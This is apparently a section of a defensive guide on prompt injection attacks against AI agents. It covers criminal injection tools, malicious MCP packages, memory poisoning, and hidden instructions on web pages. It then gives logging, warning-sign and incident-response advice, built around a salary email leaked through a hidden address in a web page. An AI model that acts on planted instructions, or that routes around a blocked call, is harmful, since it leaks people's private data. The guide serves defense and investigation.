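AgentForger gave the attacker a new agent with access to every service the employee had connected to ChatGPT. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* warns that the agent could keep working long after the original phishing attack. An investigator who checked only the employee's usual assistant would miss it.

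### Criminal use in 2026

Most of the evidence comes from security firms, which sell protection against the attacks they count. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Proofpoint found criminals developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection on closed forums. ThreatCluster's *Cybercriminals Exploit Adversarial Prompt Injection Techniques Against AI Defenses* gives a starting price of $150 a month and adds that criminals still mainly target people. Sellers evidently expect a market, but the adverts don't show that the tools work.

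The antivirus company ESET counted tens of thousands of suspicious AI toolsets in repositories in the first half of 2026, and thousands that were clearly malicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. The count covers toolsets available to download and doesn't show how many companies installed them. In April, Google and the security firm Forcepoint reported finding instructions aimed at AI agents on public web pages. Google drew on a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

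Microsoft (2026) found that companies also plant such text for marketing, using "Summarize with AI" buttons to put promotional instructions in assistants' memories. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports a total of more than 50 examples from 31 companies over 60 days. The same method could be used to steal a salary list, which would do more harm than a biased product recommendation.

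Official reports are harder to find. One is ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team about the 2025 attack. It quotes Koi's chief technology officer, so it isn't fully independent, but it provides a useful check on Koi's figures. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT counted just over 1,643 downloads in total, so the weekly rate can't have lasted much more than a week, and the number of victims may have been well below 300.

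### Attacks that nobody noticed

None of this shows how often attacks on agents succeed, because companies can't report leaks they don't notice. These leaks are easy to miss. For example, `postmark-mcp` delivered every email correctly, and a poisoned memory may have no effect for weeks.

Researchers found `postmark-mcp` and Deadbugz in public code. An attacker who hid one line in a document that one company's assistant reads would leave researchers nothing public to find. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent popular products and public packages. Similarly, a vendor's statement that it knows of no attacks is only as reliable as the logs it searched.

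### What to log

The company needs a record that lets an investigator trace an action back to the text that may have caused it. The harness should write this record and give every entry from a run the same number.

| What to record | For the salary report | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each input, its origin and a saved copy | The pay survey exactly as the assistant received it | Which text could have influenced the action |
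| The hash of every tool description, each time a server sends it | The current hash for `fetch_url` and the approved one | Whether a supplier had changed a tool |
| Each memory read or written, with its source | The employee's preferred report format | Whether an earlier session played a part |
| Each call, with all its arguments and the rule that allowed it | Every recipient and the full text of the email | What the agent tried to do |
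| Each approval, with what the screen showed | The employee's click and the addresses on display | What the person agreed to |
| Each effect, from the system where it happened | The mail server's delivery record, including blind copies | What really happened |

The last row matters because a tool can misreport what it did. With `postmark-mcp`, a log of the agent's calls would have listed only the intended recipients, but the extra address appeared in the email logs.

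The saved copy of each input matters because the survey's owner or an attacker may change the page before anyone investigates. A complete log can narrow the search for the sentence that led the model to write an address, but it can't prove which sentence did. The investigator can then rerun the task in a test system with and without the suspect page. Each version needs repeated runs because the model's output varies. If the wrong address appears in 14 of 20 runs with the page and in none without it, the page is very likely the cause.

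The log will contain salaries, so few people should be able to read it. The agent should not be able to edit it. The company should keep the log at least as long as the assistant keeps memories, because otherwise a memory could cause harm after the record of its source is gone. A language model that helps search the log, like a reviewing model, should have no tools.

### Signs of trouble

Most warning signs have harmless explanations, and monitoring software should give the reviewer enough detail to tell the difference.

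| Sign | Harmless explanation | What makes it more serious |
|---|---|---|
| A new recipient | A new department head | The address first appeared in a web page or document |
| A changed tool description | A routine update | The new text mentions other tools, files or secrecy |
| A call unrelated to the request | The model made a mistake | It follows an untrusted input, or opens private data |
| A new memory about permissions or addresses | The employee stated a preference | Its source is an email or web page |
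| A blocked call, then another route to the same destination | The model is trying to finish its task | The employee never asked for that destination |
| A new agent, login or forwarding rule | An employee set it up | The employee doesn't recognise it |

A changed tool description is a particularly weak sign of compromise by itself. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them (37%) changed. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and added 1,686 tools. At that rate, a company with 20 connectors would see about seven change in six weeks. Pinning holds back each changed tool for review, so the security team needs an urgent alert only if the text looks suspicious or the agent has already acted on it.

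### Responding to a mistaken email

Suppose the company never set up its rule on recipients, and the assistant emails the salary summary to the department heads and to an outside address that nobody recognises. The employee approved the email without reading the addresses, and a department head notices the outside address half an hour later. The cause could be an attack or an out-of-date mailing list. The company should take the same first steps in either case, because the assistant may run again before anyone knows which it was.

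1. **Stop the agent.** The IT department suspends the current session and any scheduled runs. It saves the context, the logs and a copy of the memory before anyone starts to clean up, as Fogel also advises for machines that connected to the Deadbugz server.

2. **Revoke its credentials.** The department cancels the drive and mail logins, along with any access tokens already issued. It also looks for anything that someone could have created with them, such as a forwarding rule or another agent.

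3. **Remove the tool or source.** The saved copy of the pay survey contains a hidden line with the outside address. The department blocks the page and keeps `fetch_url` off until it has compared the tool's description with the approved one. In a hosted product, an administrator can usually do this from the settings. PromptArmor notes that Claude's let an administrator block a single tool, while ChatGPT's can disable a whole app. A malicious package has to come off every machine that installed it.

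4. **Inspect and restore the memory.** The log shows that the assistant also read the page last month, with the same hidden line. The department therefore restores a copy of the memory from before that first visit, not from the day before the email. It then adds back later entries whose sources it trusts.

5. **Find what other agents read.** The department lists everything the assistant has written since the first visit. Last month's summary went to the department heads, whose own assistants may have saved parts of it. Each of those assistants needs the same memory check, and so does any agent that read their output.

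6. **Undo the effects.** The company asks the outside recipient to delete the email. It also checks the market figures in both summaries, since the page may have supplied false ones, and sends corrections.

7. **Notify those affected.** The staff whose pay was in the summary should hear what left the company and when. The company may also have to tell a regulator. It should warn the survey's owner, whose site may be exposing other companies' agents.

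Some of these steps can't wait for the others to finish. If the assistant has paid a false invoice, someone should call the bank while the IT department is still cancelling logins. Legal deadlines for reporting a leak may also start when the company learns of it, so its lawyers need to know on the first day.

If the cause was only an old mailing list, the company can skip the memory checks, but the last two steps still apply because salary data left the company. If the log is incomplete, the company has to assume that the attacker saw everything the assistant's logins could open, and it may have to replace many more passwords and notify many more people.

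Before the assistant goes back into use, it needs new logins and the missing rule on recipients. The tester should also run it against the saved copy of the hostile page and confirm in the mail server's log that nothing reaches the outside address.
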